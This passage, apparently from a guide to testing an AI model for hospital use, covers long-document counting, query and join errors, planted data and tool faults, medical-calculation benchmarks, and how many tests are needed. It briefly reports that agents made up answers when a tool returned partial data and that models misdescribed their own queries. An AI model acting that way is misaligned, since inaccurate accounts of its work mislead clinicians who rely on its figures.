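| Mistral Large 3, many documents | 85.5% | 61.3% | 52.4% |

At 32K tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B did about as well on questions about many documents as on questions about single documents. By 200K, its accuracy had fallen by 33 points on many documents but by less than 3 on single documents, a weakness that a short test would have missed.

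Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, processing 172 billion tokens with 35 models. Accuracy again fell fastest on aggregation questions, which combine information from many documents. As the context grew from 32K to 200K tokens, the accuracy of Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about single documents and from 93.1% to 60.7% on aggregation questions.

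These figures don't separate the effect of longer text from the effect of more records. The 2025 test had 110 documents at 32K tokens and 637 at 200K, so at the longer length a question about all the leases required more lookups as well as a search through more text. Both studies tested only models with downloadable weights, which leaves out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Aggregation also made some models keep writing until they reached their output limit. In the 2025 study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did this on 0.3% of aggregation questions at 32K and 37% at 200K, but models rarely did it on single-document questions. In the larger study, these runaway answers were most common at temperature zero. A hospital that chooses that setting for consistency should check how many of its long counts never finish.

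### Labelling records one at a time

One objection to these tests is that nobody needs to give a model 1,000 notes at once, because software can send it one note at a time, store each label and count the labels exactly. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this could work for OOLONG's synthetic part, but argue that many people upload a large file and ask a question.

The evidence mostly supports the objection when records are independent. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) compared several methods on 199 synthetic OOLONG questions, with documents of up to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.2% when it read the whole document. It scored 71.8% as a coding agent, which mostly searched the text for patterns instead of reading each record. When one GPT-5 agent wrote a program that divided the records among many other agents, the score rose to 81.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.8% with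 the same method.

Counting was still a weak point. The GPT-5 system averaged 69.3% on questions with numerical answers, compared with 86.5% on questions about labels. Lumer and Paul attribute the gap to the scoring rule, which deducts points for even small miscounts. The system also did worse on long documents, scoring between 53% and 80% at each length from 131K tokens upwards, though each length had only about 15 questions.

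In Ehrlich and Blackman's system, ordinary software sends each record to a model, checks the format of the reply and retries any that fail. The system averaged 74.8, about 29 points more than Opus 4.6 without tools. Some records may still fail after several tries, so a hospital should check that the number of labels matches the number of notes before relying on a total.

Counting labels exactly does not correct the ones that are wrong. In the example of 1,000 notes, an exact count of the labels still gives 39 events. But the method produces a list of the 39 flagged notes, which a nurse can check. To estimate how many events the assistant missed, the nurse would also have to read a sample of the notes it didn't flag.

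Combining partial results can introduce errors too. Sandlund trained a small model to split long documents into pieces of at most 8,000 tokens and combine the results from each piece. The model matched GPT-5.4 on OOLONG for most documents of 80K tokens or more, but errors in labelling and merging accumulated. On a RULER task that involves finding the most common words, its score fell from 100% at 10K tokens to 18% at 320K because its method discarded information.

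A hospital could lose information in a similar way by asking each ward for its most common kind of event:

| Ward | Most common event | Medication errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 falls | 4 |
| B | 5 infections | 4 |
| C | 5 pressure sores | 4 |

If these are all the events, medication errors are the most common kind in the hospital, with 12, even though they are not the most common on any ward. So each ward has to report its full counts, not just its most common kind.

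### When records depend on one another

Labelling records one at a time works badly when the meaning of one depends on another. In the *Critical Role* transcripts, players may discuss a spell for many turns before casting it, mention it again an hour later, or go back and change what happened. A program that counted every mention would count some spells several times.

Searching for the relevant passages did not solve this. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code, with up to five steps for each question. With these tools, it scored about 16 points lower on one episode, and 18 points lower on two, than when it read the full transcripts. This simple system looked at selected passages, so the result doesn't show that carefully reading the whole transcript in overlapping sections would also fail.

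Hospital notes are somewhere between text messages and these transcripts. A night nurse may write "found on floor at 3 a.m.", a doctor may order an X-ray "after the fall", and a physiotherapist may mention "Tuesday's fall" a week later. A model that reads these notes separately could count one fall as three.

Giving the assistant all of one patient's notes together would help it recognise when several notes describe the same event, and most patients' notes are short enough to avoid the problems of very long texts. The assistant could record the patient, date, kind of event and supporting notes for each event, and software could then count the events. This method would still miscount an event that affects several patients, such as a faulty batch of a drug, unless the hospital decides whether to count it as one event or several. The tester should include both events that appear in several notes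 and events that affect several patients.

### Supplying the total in advance

Another approach is for software to calculate the total before the model answers, so the model only has to interpret it. In July 2026, Song, Yin and colleagues tested this on 174 tasks based on OOLONG's synthetic records (*Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*). In each task, the model had to choose between two actions. For instance, it might have to decide whether to act immediately, which was the right choice if more than 100 different users had reported an error.

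| Method | Qwen 3.6 (35B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the full text, best result | 31.0% | 43.1% |
| Receiving the total | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| Reading the full text, only documents that fit | 57.4% | 79.8% |
| Receiving the total, same documents | 96.8% | 100% |

The first comparison exaggerates the benefit because 80 of the 174 documents were too long for the models to read and were automatically counted as wrong. Supplying the total still helped considerably on the other 94. Qwen did little better than chance when it read the text itself, since guessing would get about half of these two-choice tasks right.

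Song and colleagues estimated the supplied totals with HyperLogLog, which turns each user's identity into a random-looking number and keeps a small summary of the numbers seen. The same user always produces the same number, so repeats don't raise the count. With the researchers' settings, the typical error is about 2.3%, however many records there are. A hospital with a few thousand patients doesn't need to estimate, because ordinary software can store every patient number and count them exactly. On a larger set of 1,200 tasks, both models got every answer right when they wrote and ran code to calculate the exact result.

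But the records in these experiments already had labels and user identities, so the software only had to count. The study did not test whether a model could extract that information from ordinary prose, which is the hardest part of the hospital's job. Two notes about the same fall may share a patient number but usually won't share an event number.

Song and colleagues also replaced the supplied totals with false ones that supported the opposite choice. Qwen followed the false total in 92.8% of 3,969 tasks, and Gemma did so every time. If faulty labels make the hospital's software count 39 events instead of 20, the assistant will probably repeat that figure, even if it could have found the error by reading the notes.

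## Testing analysis done with code and databases

When records are already in a database, the assistant can write a query that selects the relevant rows and adds them up, or a short program for a more complicated analysis. The computer then does the arithmetic exactly. Apart from the occasional miscopied result, errors come from what the assistant told the computer to calculate. The assistant may choose the wrong table, formula or filter, join two tables incorrectly, or divide by the wrong number of patients. These are usually silent errors, because the code still runs and the answer looks plausible.

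*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analysis that selects patients by visit date when it should select them by diagnosis date. A model's explanation of its query can also be wrong, for instance by describing trial accounts as excluded when the query included them.

Code written by AI models often runs but gives a wrong answer. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), AI agents wrote code to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Of the programs that produced an answer, 64.8% gave a wrong one in the worst of four set-ups and 20.7% in the best. Wrong filters caused 39 failures in the worst set-up and 3 in the best. Wrong units caused 7 failures in the best set-up.

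### Joins and denominators

A join combines rows from two tables that have a value in common, such as a patient number. Suppose a pharmacist asks for the total daily dose of a drug for all patients who had a visit in March. One table lists each patient's dose, and another lists the visits. Joining them produces one row for every visit:

| Patient | Daily dose | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Ahmed | 100 mg | 3 March |
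| Mrs Ahmed | 100 mg | 17 March |
| Mr Brown | 200 mg | 5 March |
| Mr Brown | 200 mg | 20 March |
| Ms Costa | 300 mg | 9 March |
| Ms Costa | 300 mg | 24 March |

The three patients take 600 mg a day between them, but the dose column adds up to 1,200 mg. The average is still 200 mg, because every patient appears twice, so a tester who checked only the average would miss the error. If Ms Costa had ten visits, the average would be wrong too.

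The query should find each patient who had at least one visit in March and add that patient's dose once. Adding up only the distinct values in the dose column also gives 600 mg here, but it undercounts when two patients take the same dose.

A join can also lose rows, because an inner join keeps only rows that have a match in both tables. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) describes a model's query that joined schools to their test scores with an inner join, which would leave out every school without scores. Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, point out that a user can easily discard an unnecessary column but may never notice that the number of rows is wrong.

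Lost rows often make the denominator of a rate too small. If 20 of a hospital's 500 patients fell last year, the rate is 4%. But suppose the query joins the patients to a table of fall-risk assessments, and only 250 patients have one, including all 20 who fell. The query will then return 8%.

Agents can also use the wrong kind of average. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of 210 data tasks, describes an agent that took a simple average of prices when it should have weighted them by sales. If a shop sells 90 units at $10 and 10 units at $20, the average price per unit sold is $11, but the simple average of the two prices is $15.

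Another of their cases involves advertising spending. A table that should have had one current row per account had two for account A001. The next step joined this table to the spending figures, which doubled the reported spending for that account from 10,000 to 20,000. A third step added up the accounts, so the company's total came out as 35,000 instead of 25,000, and the average per account as 17,500 instead of 12,500. Someone who saw only the company total would have no reason to look for a duplicate row two steps earlier.

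Lei and colleagues scored the same work in two ways to measure how far such errors spread. The first method tested each step separately with correct inputs, and the second gave a step no credit if any earlier step it relied on was wrong. When GPT-5 built whole data systems from scratch, it scored 62 out of 100 by the first method and 31 by the second. About three-quarters of its calculation errors came from an earlier step. A hospital can use both scores to decide whether to improve individual steps or add checks between them.

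### Can another model find the errors?

Studies of the queries that models write from plain-English questions help to explain why error messages are not enough. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) summarises an analysis of 4,602 incorrect queries by Shen and colleagues. Mistakes about which tables and columns exist caused over 80% of the queries that failed to run. But on BIRD, 36.1% of the errors came from misunderstanding the question or the data, which often produces a query that runs. (Some of those may have been correct queries, given the faults in BIRD's answer key.)

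A hospital might therefore ask a second model to review each query. In another study that the paper summarises, the best models were only 75% accurate at judging whether a query had such an error. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 queries, 40 of which are wrong, and the reviewer is 75% accurate on both right and wrong queries. It would flag 30 of the wrong queries and 240 of the correct ones, so staff would have to check 270 queries to find 30 errors, and the other 10 would be missed.

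### Planting faults in the data

Real databases contain errors, so a test on clean tables will make the assistant look better than it is. The tester can start with a clean table whose answer is known, then add one fault at a time. The question is again the total daily dose for the three patients, and the correct answer is 600 mg. The last column of the table below gives the answer the assistant would reach if it overlooked the fault.

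| Fault | What the tester does | Correct answer | Telling wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Enters Mrs Ahmed's row twice | 600 mg | 700 mg |
| Missing value | Deletes Mr Brown's dose | No total, dose missing | 400 mg |
| Mixed units | Rewrites Ms Costa's 300 mg as 0.3 g | 600 mg | 300.3 mg |
| Changed column meaning | Changes the doses from mg a day to mg per tablet, at four tablets a day, and updates the column's description | 600 mg | 150 mg |
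| Partial result | Makes the database leave out Mrs Ahmed | No total, or a second attempt | 500 mg |
| Stale result | Raises Mr Brown's dose to 250 mg but returns yesterday's data | 650 mg, or a warning that the data is old | 600 mg |

Some items should look faulty but be correct. If Mrs Ahmed has two prescriptions for 100 mg, with different prescription numbers, the total is 700 mg, and an assistant that deletes every similar row will get the total wrong. The tester should also count how often the assistant reports a fault in the clean table, since staff will start to ignore its warnings if most are false.

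*RADAR* (2025) used this method on a large scale. Its 2,980 table-question pairs cover five kinds of fault, including missing values, extreme values and contradictory entries. The leading models of the time did reasonably well on clean tables and much worse on faulty ones.

### Making tools fail

The last two faults in the table are in the tool rather than the data. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents with four tool faults: a tool that takes too long to reply, a tool that disappears, a renamed input, and a wrong value returned in the usual format. The results depended mainly on how visible the fault was. An agent can react to an error message, but a wrong value in the usual format looks like any other result.

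Partial results from a tool are especially risky. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault. The agents tended to admit failure when a tool refused a request outright, but they made up answers up to 38% of the time when it returned only some of the data.

The researchers also found that AI judges agreed less when classifying the agents' behaviour than when checking their answers. Agreement between two judges was 0.58 when they sorted the behaviour into categories and 0.91 when they compared the answers with the correct ones, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Testers should therefore check the final figure against the correct answer wherever possible, instead of asking a model to describe what went wrong.

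*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) addresses online services that accept a request they can't interpret and still report success. For example, if the assistant asks for visits on "ward 7B" and the service doesn't recognise the filter name, it might return the visits for every ward. The paper proposes checks that run outside the model. The software withholds a result that breaks an exact rule, but passes it on with a warning if it only looks unusual compared with past results.

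A model can't detect some faults from the data it receives. If yesterday's data arrives without a date, the assistant has no way to detect that it is old. The hospital still needs to run this test, because it is testing the whole system, but the fix is for the database to put a date on every reply.

### Checking the steps

A correct figure can come from a faulty process that will get the next patient's figure wrong. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers planted such faults in agents that extract values from datasheets. Grading only the answers caught none of the 50 planted faults in runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Checking which tools the agent used caught all 50, with no false alarms in 207 normal runs.

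That perfect score is little evidence that the check would catch other faults, because the researchers had planted the faults by withholding the same tools that the check tested for. An agent that used all the right tools on the wrong document would have passed.

The hospital therefore needs to check what each step did as well as whether it happened. The tester can save every query and record the number of rows and patients before and after each join. In the dose example, the join turned three rows into six without adding a patient, so a simple rule could have stopped the calculation before it produced a total. The tester should also record the filters, units and date of the data, and compare them with a list an expert wrote in advance.

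### Fail Loudly

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) built automatic checks of this kind into the software that runs an agent's code. They compared their system with DS-STAR, an earlier agent that reviews its own plans and results. Both used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 data analysis tasks from three public tests.

| Outcome | DS-STAR | System with added checks |
|---|---|---|
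| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Share of tasks with either problem | 46.4% | 29.7% |

The agent has to declare which tables each operation uses, and the software compares the operation with what it has recorded about those tables. For example, if the agent filters for the country "United States" but the software's complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the software rejects the query and returns the list. If the software has recorded only some of the column's values, it runs the query, because "United States" might be among the rest.

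Another check covers joins. In one task, DS-STAR had to put two top-five rankings side by side but didn't specify how to match them, so the computer combined every row of one with every row of the other into a neat table of 25 rows. The new system rejected this operation before it ran, and the agent then matched the entries by rank. If a filter or join returns no rows, the software reports the likely cause but leaves the decision to the agent, because an empty result can be correct.

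These checks worked best on errors in combining and reshaping data, which fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers. Errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The software can reject a country that isn't in the table, but it accepts the query if the agent filters for Canada when the question is about the USA. A hospital using similar checks would catch a misspelled ward name but would not notice if the agent chose the wrong ward and spelled its name correctly.

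The code checks also account for only part of the improvement, and reading the source files carefully mattered at least as much. When Yan and colleagues turned off the checks, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead turned off the part of the system that finds and reads relevant material before the analysis starts, silent errors rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made.

Even the full system made a silent error in 27% of the tasks. The true share may be higher, because the researchers looked for silent errors only in runs that scored zero, and some tasks gave partial credit. On the easy questions in one test, the new system got 80.6% correct, compared with 86.1% for DS-STAR.

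### Errors that carry forward

People analysing data rarely stop at one question. A safety officer might ask for all falls in March, exclude patients under 65, change the definition of a fall, and later ask for the original figure again. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 68 analyses of this kind, which had 2,225 questions in total, an average of 33 each. The code and its results stayed in memory from one question to the next.

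The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 48.45% right. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of an analysis and the last. For each model, between 52% and 69% of errors were of kinds specific to long analyses. The most common kind was an answer that was wrong only because an earlier result was wrong. Forgetting earlier information was less common.

Length may not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell when a question depended on more of the earlier ones or required returning to an earlier version of the analysis. The models also took fewer steps per question as they went on, which may have given them fewer chances to detect an early mistake.

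Clearing a model's stored code and results partway through an analysis does not reliably improve the analysis. Xu and colleagues did this once during each analysis, while the model could still read the conversation. Analyses that had been going badly improved slightly, but those that had been going well got much worse, because the model had to rebuild correct results it had lost.

The tester can check whether the hospital assistant carries errors forward by asking the same question at the end of a long session and in a new session that supplies the correct earlier results. If the assistant is wrong only in the long session, it probably made a mistake on an earlier question. The tester can also insert a wrong subtotal early in a session and count how many later answers repeat the error.

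### Why medical scores range from 34% to 87%

Two 2026 studies of medical calculation with tools reported very different results. In January, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (*MedMCP-Calc*, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 clinical scenarios. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 33.9% of its calculations right. In October, *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* reported a score of 86.7% on the corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, using a small 8-billion-parameter model to read the notes.

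The main reason is that the tasks are different:

| | MedMCP-Calc | October study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A vague request, such as how great a patient's risk is | Specifies what to calculate |
| Calculators needed | Usually several, which the model has to choose | One |
| Patient's details | In a hospital database that the model has to query | In a note that comes with the question |
| Formula | From memory or a web search | In a program written and checked beforehand |
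| Training for the task | None for the 23 models | Examples for the same 55 calculators |

Each extra job in the left-hand column adds a chance of error. Claude Opus 4.5 chose 67% of the calculators it needed and found 71% of the patient details. If a calculation needs three details and the model has an independent 71% chance of finding each, it will find all three 36% of the time, and it must still use the right formula.

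All of the models could run Python, but GPT-5 did so an average of only 0.06 times per task and Gemini 3 Pro 0.65 times, compared with 3.93 for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the models also hardly ever looked up a formula. Running code doesn't help if the formula or the patient's details are wrong. Llama 3.1 70B ran Python 3.41 times per task and got only 1% of its calculations right. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to plan its work and use the tools heavily, which raised its score from 3.1% to 15.0%.

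The 33.9% may be somewhat too low, because a vague question can have more than one reasonable set of calculators, and the answer key lists only one. It is also out of date, as Anthropic has released several stronger models since Claude Opus 4.5.

The October study avoided most of these difficulties by dividing the work. GPT-5.5 wrote one program for each calculator, tested it on eight examples and had up to four rounds to repair it. The small model only had to copy the patient's details into a form. In one example, it correctly found the age, weight and creatinine of an 87-year-old man, and the program calculated his creatinine clearance as 25.2.

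Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 came from reading the notes and 66 from the programs, including the way they rounded or formatted answers. One reading error involved a patient taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol. The model didn't infer that he had high cholesterol, so his heart risk score was 4 instead of 5.

One of the faulty programs converted doses between steroids. It searched each drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", which contains the same word, so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and gave an equivalent dexamethasone dose of 4.89 mg instead of about 6 mg. A program repeats such an error for every patient on the affected drug, but eight random examples may not include that drug. The tester should run each program on every drug, unit and branch of the formula it handles.

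How the hospital's doctors phrase their questions may determine which of the two scores is the better guide. "What is Mrs Ahmed's creatinine clearance?" resembles the questions in the October study, while "Is this dose safe for her?" is closer to those in MedMCP-Calc. The tester can ask the assistant both kinds of question about the same 200 patients and compare the error rates.

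## How many tests are enough

Two hundred patients are enough to reveal a large difference between two error rates, but too few to show that the assistant meets the hospital's limit of 1 wrong answer in 1,000. Even if it got all 200 right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. To show that it meets the limit at the usual 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 3,000 independent tests with no errors.

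### The rule of three

If an assistant's failure probability is p, its chance of getting n independent questions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assistant exactly at the 0.1% limit would therefore get 3,000 questions right about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), and a worse one would do so less often. This is what 95% confidence means here. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, since that also depends on how good it seemed before the test.

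If a model passes all n tests, the tester can find the highest plausible failure probability, p, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The answer is close to 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 |
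| 1 in 292,000 | 875,000 |

The last row is the hospital's limit for dangerous errors. At 200 calculations a day, the assistant would take 12 years to do 875,000.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that seeing no events doesn't make the risk zero. A rare failure can take many tests to appear even once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calculates that it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an output with a 1% probability, and points out that one appearance is too few to estimate the probability reliably.

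A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. The hospital can reduce this problem by running more tests and allowing a few failures. This table shows how often assistants of different quality would pass:

| True failure probability | No failures in 3,000 | At most 5 failures in 10,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 57% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 98% |

The hospital has to choose the rule before it starts testing. Suppose its rule allows no failures in 3,000 tests, but it sees one and runs 1,744 more to try to pass under a rule that allows one failure in 4,744. Each rule alone would pass a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit 5% of the time, but switching to the second rule after failing the first raises that to nearly 8%.

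Rare kinds of request need their own tests. Suppose one request in 1,000 involves a patient weighed in pounds, and an assistant gets 40% of those requests wrong. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include only about three such patients on average, so the assistant would have a 30% chance of making none of these errors in the sample.

A hospital may care more about how a model performs over the next year than about its failure probability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. As a simple example, suppose the hospital initially considers every failure probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next m calculations are all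 correct is 3,001 ÷ (3,001 + m). That is about 50% for the next 3,000 calculations and about 4% for the 73,000 calculations in a year of use.

The result depends on that initial assumption, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report results for a range of assumptions. They also assume that each task starts in a new session. If earlier questions remain in the session, one mistake can cause others, and the tests are no longer independent.

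### Why the normal approximation misleads

A confidence interval is a range of failure probabilities compatible with the test results. A good method for 95% intervals captures the true value in 95% of tests. For a safety limit only the upper end matters, and many people calculate it with the normal approximation:

upper limit = f + 1.645 × √(f × (1 − f) ÷ n)

Here f is the share of tests that failed. The formula assumes that f would follow a bell curve if the tester repeated the whole set of tests many times. With no failures, f and the upper limit are both zero, which would mean the assistant could never fail. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.088%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the assistant had met the hospital's limit.

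| Method | Upper limit, no failures in 3,000 | Upper limit, 1 failure in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.088% |
| Wilson | 0.090% | 0.149% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0998% | 0.158% |
| Bayesian, all values equally likely at first | 0.0998% | 0.158% |

The Clopper–Pearson method finds the failure probability at which the model would have only a 5% chance of failing as few times as it did. With no failures in n tests, this gives the rule of three, an upper limit of about 3/n. The Wilson method still uses the bell curve but calculates its width from each candidate failure probability instead of the observed failure rate f, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero when there are no failures. The Bayesian method starts with beliefs about the failure probability and updates them using the test results.

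Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated tests whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and intervals for smaller tests did so even less often. They accept the approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but their simulated accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. When accuracy is near 100%, even 3,000 questions may produce only one or two failures, too few for the approximation to be reliable.

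Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian methods because Clopper–Pearson intervals are often wider than necessary, but the extra width is useful for a safety limit. Under the Wilson method, a system would pass with 2,703 correct answers and no errors. A system whose true error rate is at the 0.1% limit has a 6.7% chance of achieving this, which is more than the 5% the hospital intended to allow.

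### Why 5,000 variants can be worth 320 tests

All these methods assume independent tests, but variants of one template are not independent. If a template's wording leads the assistant to use last year's creatinine, it will probably make that mistake in most of the variants. If it gets them all right, that is only weak evidence that it can handle other wordings.

The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results are. It is 0 if two variants of the same template are no more likely to share a result than two from different templates, and 1 if all the variants of a template pass or fail together. With m variants of each template, the test has the precision of this many independent items:

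effective number = total items ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the hospital writes 100 templates and generates 50 variants of each, and results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 5,000 items count as about 320 independent ones. If the assistant gets them all right, the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 0.9% on its error rate, compared with 0.06% for 5,000 independent items. Adding more variants hardly helps, because 100 templates can never count as more than 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333, independent items.

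The hospital needs more templates. At the same correlation, each of these designs is worth 3,000 independent items:

| Variants per template | Templates | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1,320 | 6,600 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 11,100 |
| 50 | 942 | 47,100 |

Few hospitals could write 900 templates by hand, but a hospital could take many different wordings from doctors' past requests. Or it could have doctors enter every request through the same form. Copies of that form, filled in with values drawn at random from real patients, would then be independent tests, because the assistant would never see another wording.

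A tester who sees no failures can't tell whether failures cluster, so they have to take the correlation from an earlier test or assume a value. The most cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count each template once, which for 100 templates gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate.

### Planning the number of templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026) checked how well this kind of planning works on real results. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, the template test whose claims about reasoning are disputed. Qiu had a small Qwen model answer its questions and repeatedly drew sets of 100. When each question came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between sets. When the 100 questions came from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and intervals that treated the questions as independent contained the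 true score only 51% of the time.

The correlation in the pilot data was 0.74. From this, the simple formula predicted that scores would vary 2.8 times as much with 10 templates as with 100, but on questions outside the pilot they varied 3.5 times as much. The formula assumes an endless supply of templates, whereas the test with 100 templates used a large share of those that existed, which made its scores unusually stable. After Qiu allowed for this, the prediction from a typical pilot was almost exactly right, though predictions from individual pilots were off by up to 16%.

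Clustering is much weaker in some tests. In a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, differences between projects explained only about 3% of the variation in a typical AI system's results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Qiu recommends a pilot with several questions from each of at least 15 sources. No two sources can come from the same original material. GSM-Symbolic, for example, has easy and hard templates based on the same original question, so one could end up in the pilot and the other in the final test. Similarly, if the hospital bases three templates on one incident report, it should treat them as one source.

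A pilot can also need more answers than the test it is meant to plan. Qiu's needed 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one full test, so it is worthwhile only if the hospital reuses the result. The correlation may also change with the model, so an old estimate could be unreliable after an upgrade.

Testers can also adjust for clustering after a test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a measure of uncertainty that accounts for a model's tendency to get related questions right or wrong together. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the usual one. The adjustment is unreliable with only a few clusters.

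### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the overall accuracy and the differences between templates together. A simple version is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + t,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the assistant's overall level and t is the effect of the template. The model treats the values of t as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they vary. If a is 6, an average template has an accuracy of 99.75%. A hard template with t at −3 has an accuracy of 95.3%.

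NIST applied mixed models to AI tests in AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* (2026) summarises. AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a test's exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The hospital needs generalized accuracy because it will see new patients. Generalized accuracy is less certain because another set of questions might have been harder. Two AI models can differ significantly on a test's own questions without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

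NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three public tests. Mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because mixed models make extra assumptions, such as that t follows a bell curve. That assumption fits badly if the assistant fails constantly on one template and almost never on the rest. And if the assistant hardly ever fails, there is little data for estimating how the templates differ.

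### Running the same question again

Test results vary for two reasons. Different questions vary in difficulty, and the assistant may answer the same question differently each time. If the tester asks n independent questions K times each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W ÷ K) ÷ n,

where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs of the same question. Repeating the questions reduces only the second part. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

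If the total number of answers, N = n × K, is fixed, the variance is (K × B + W) ÷ N, which is lowest when K is 1. The hospital will therefore estimate the overall failure rate more precisely from 3,000 different questions than from 300 questions asked ten times each. Repeats make sense when new questions take a lot of work to prepare, as with real charts that an expert has to read.

Running each test case several times also shows whether an assistant always fails on the same 1% of patients or fails 1% of the time on every patient. The average score is the same in both cases.

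Repeats are especially useful for comparing two systems on the same questions, such as a model before and after an update. Questions that are hard for one system are usually hard for the other, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out when the results are compared question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs. On a programming test with 164 questions, comparing the systems' separate averages could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Comparing question by question and averaging over repeats lowered that threshold to 2–4 points.

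*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated whole tests 30 times to see how often a single run gives a misleading ranking. On one set of questions that require combining facts, the best prompting method beat the runner-up in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not consistently reduce the variation, and in several cases the scores varied more than at 0.7.

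A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can prevent changes in server load from altering the model's output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes free software that produces the same output each time but runs about 34% slower. This makes a failure easier to reproduce and investigate, but the assistant will still fail on that input.

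*Dating the Model* (2026) found that some systems insert the current date into the model's hidden instructions, so the same question can also get a different answer a month later. This matters for the hospital because its requirement refers to creatinine results from the past 24 hours. The tester should record the date of every run and include some tests with simulated dates.

Miller argues that lowering the temperature only to make scores steadier is a mistake. Suppose the assistant answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it might always get the first right and the second wrong. That would remove the variation between runs but widen the gap between the questions from 20 percentage points to 100.

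### What majority voting can fix

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the system answers a question several times and reports the most common answer. Suppose five independent runs each have a probability p of giving the same wrong answer, and are otherwise right. The vote is wrong if at least three runs are wrong, which has a probability of

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If a model has a 10% chance of getting a question wrong each time, a majority vote of five independent answers is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the vote is wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than using a single answer. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches 0% for the first kind of question and 100% for the second.

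Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, measured this on templates for school word problems. These are the failure rates of a small Qwen mathematics model on two of them:

| Template | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
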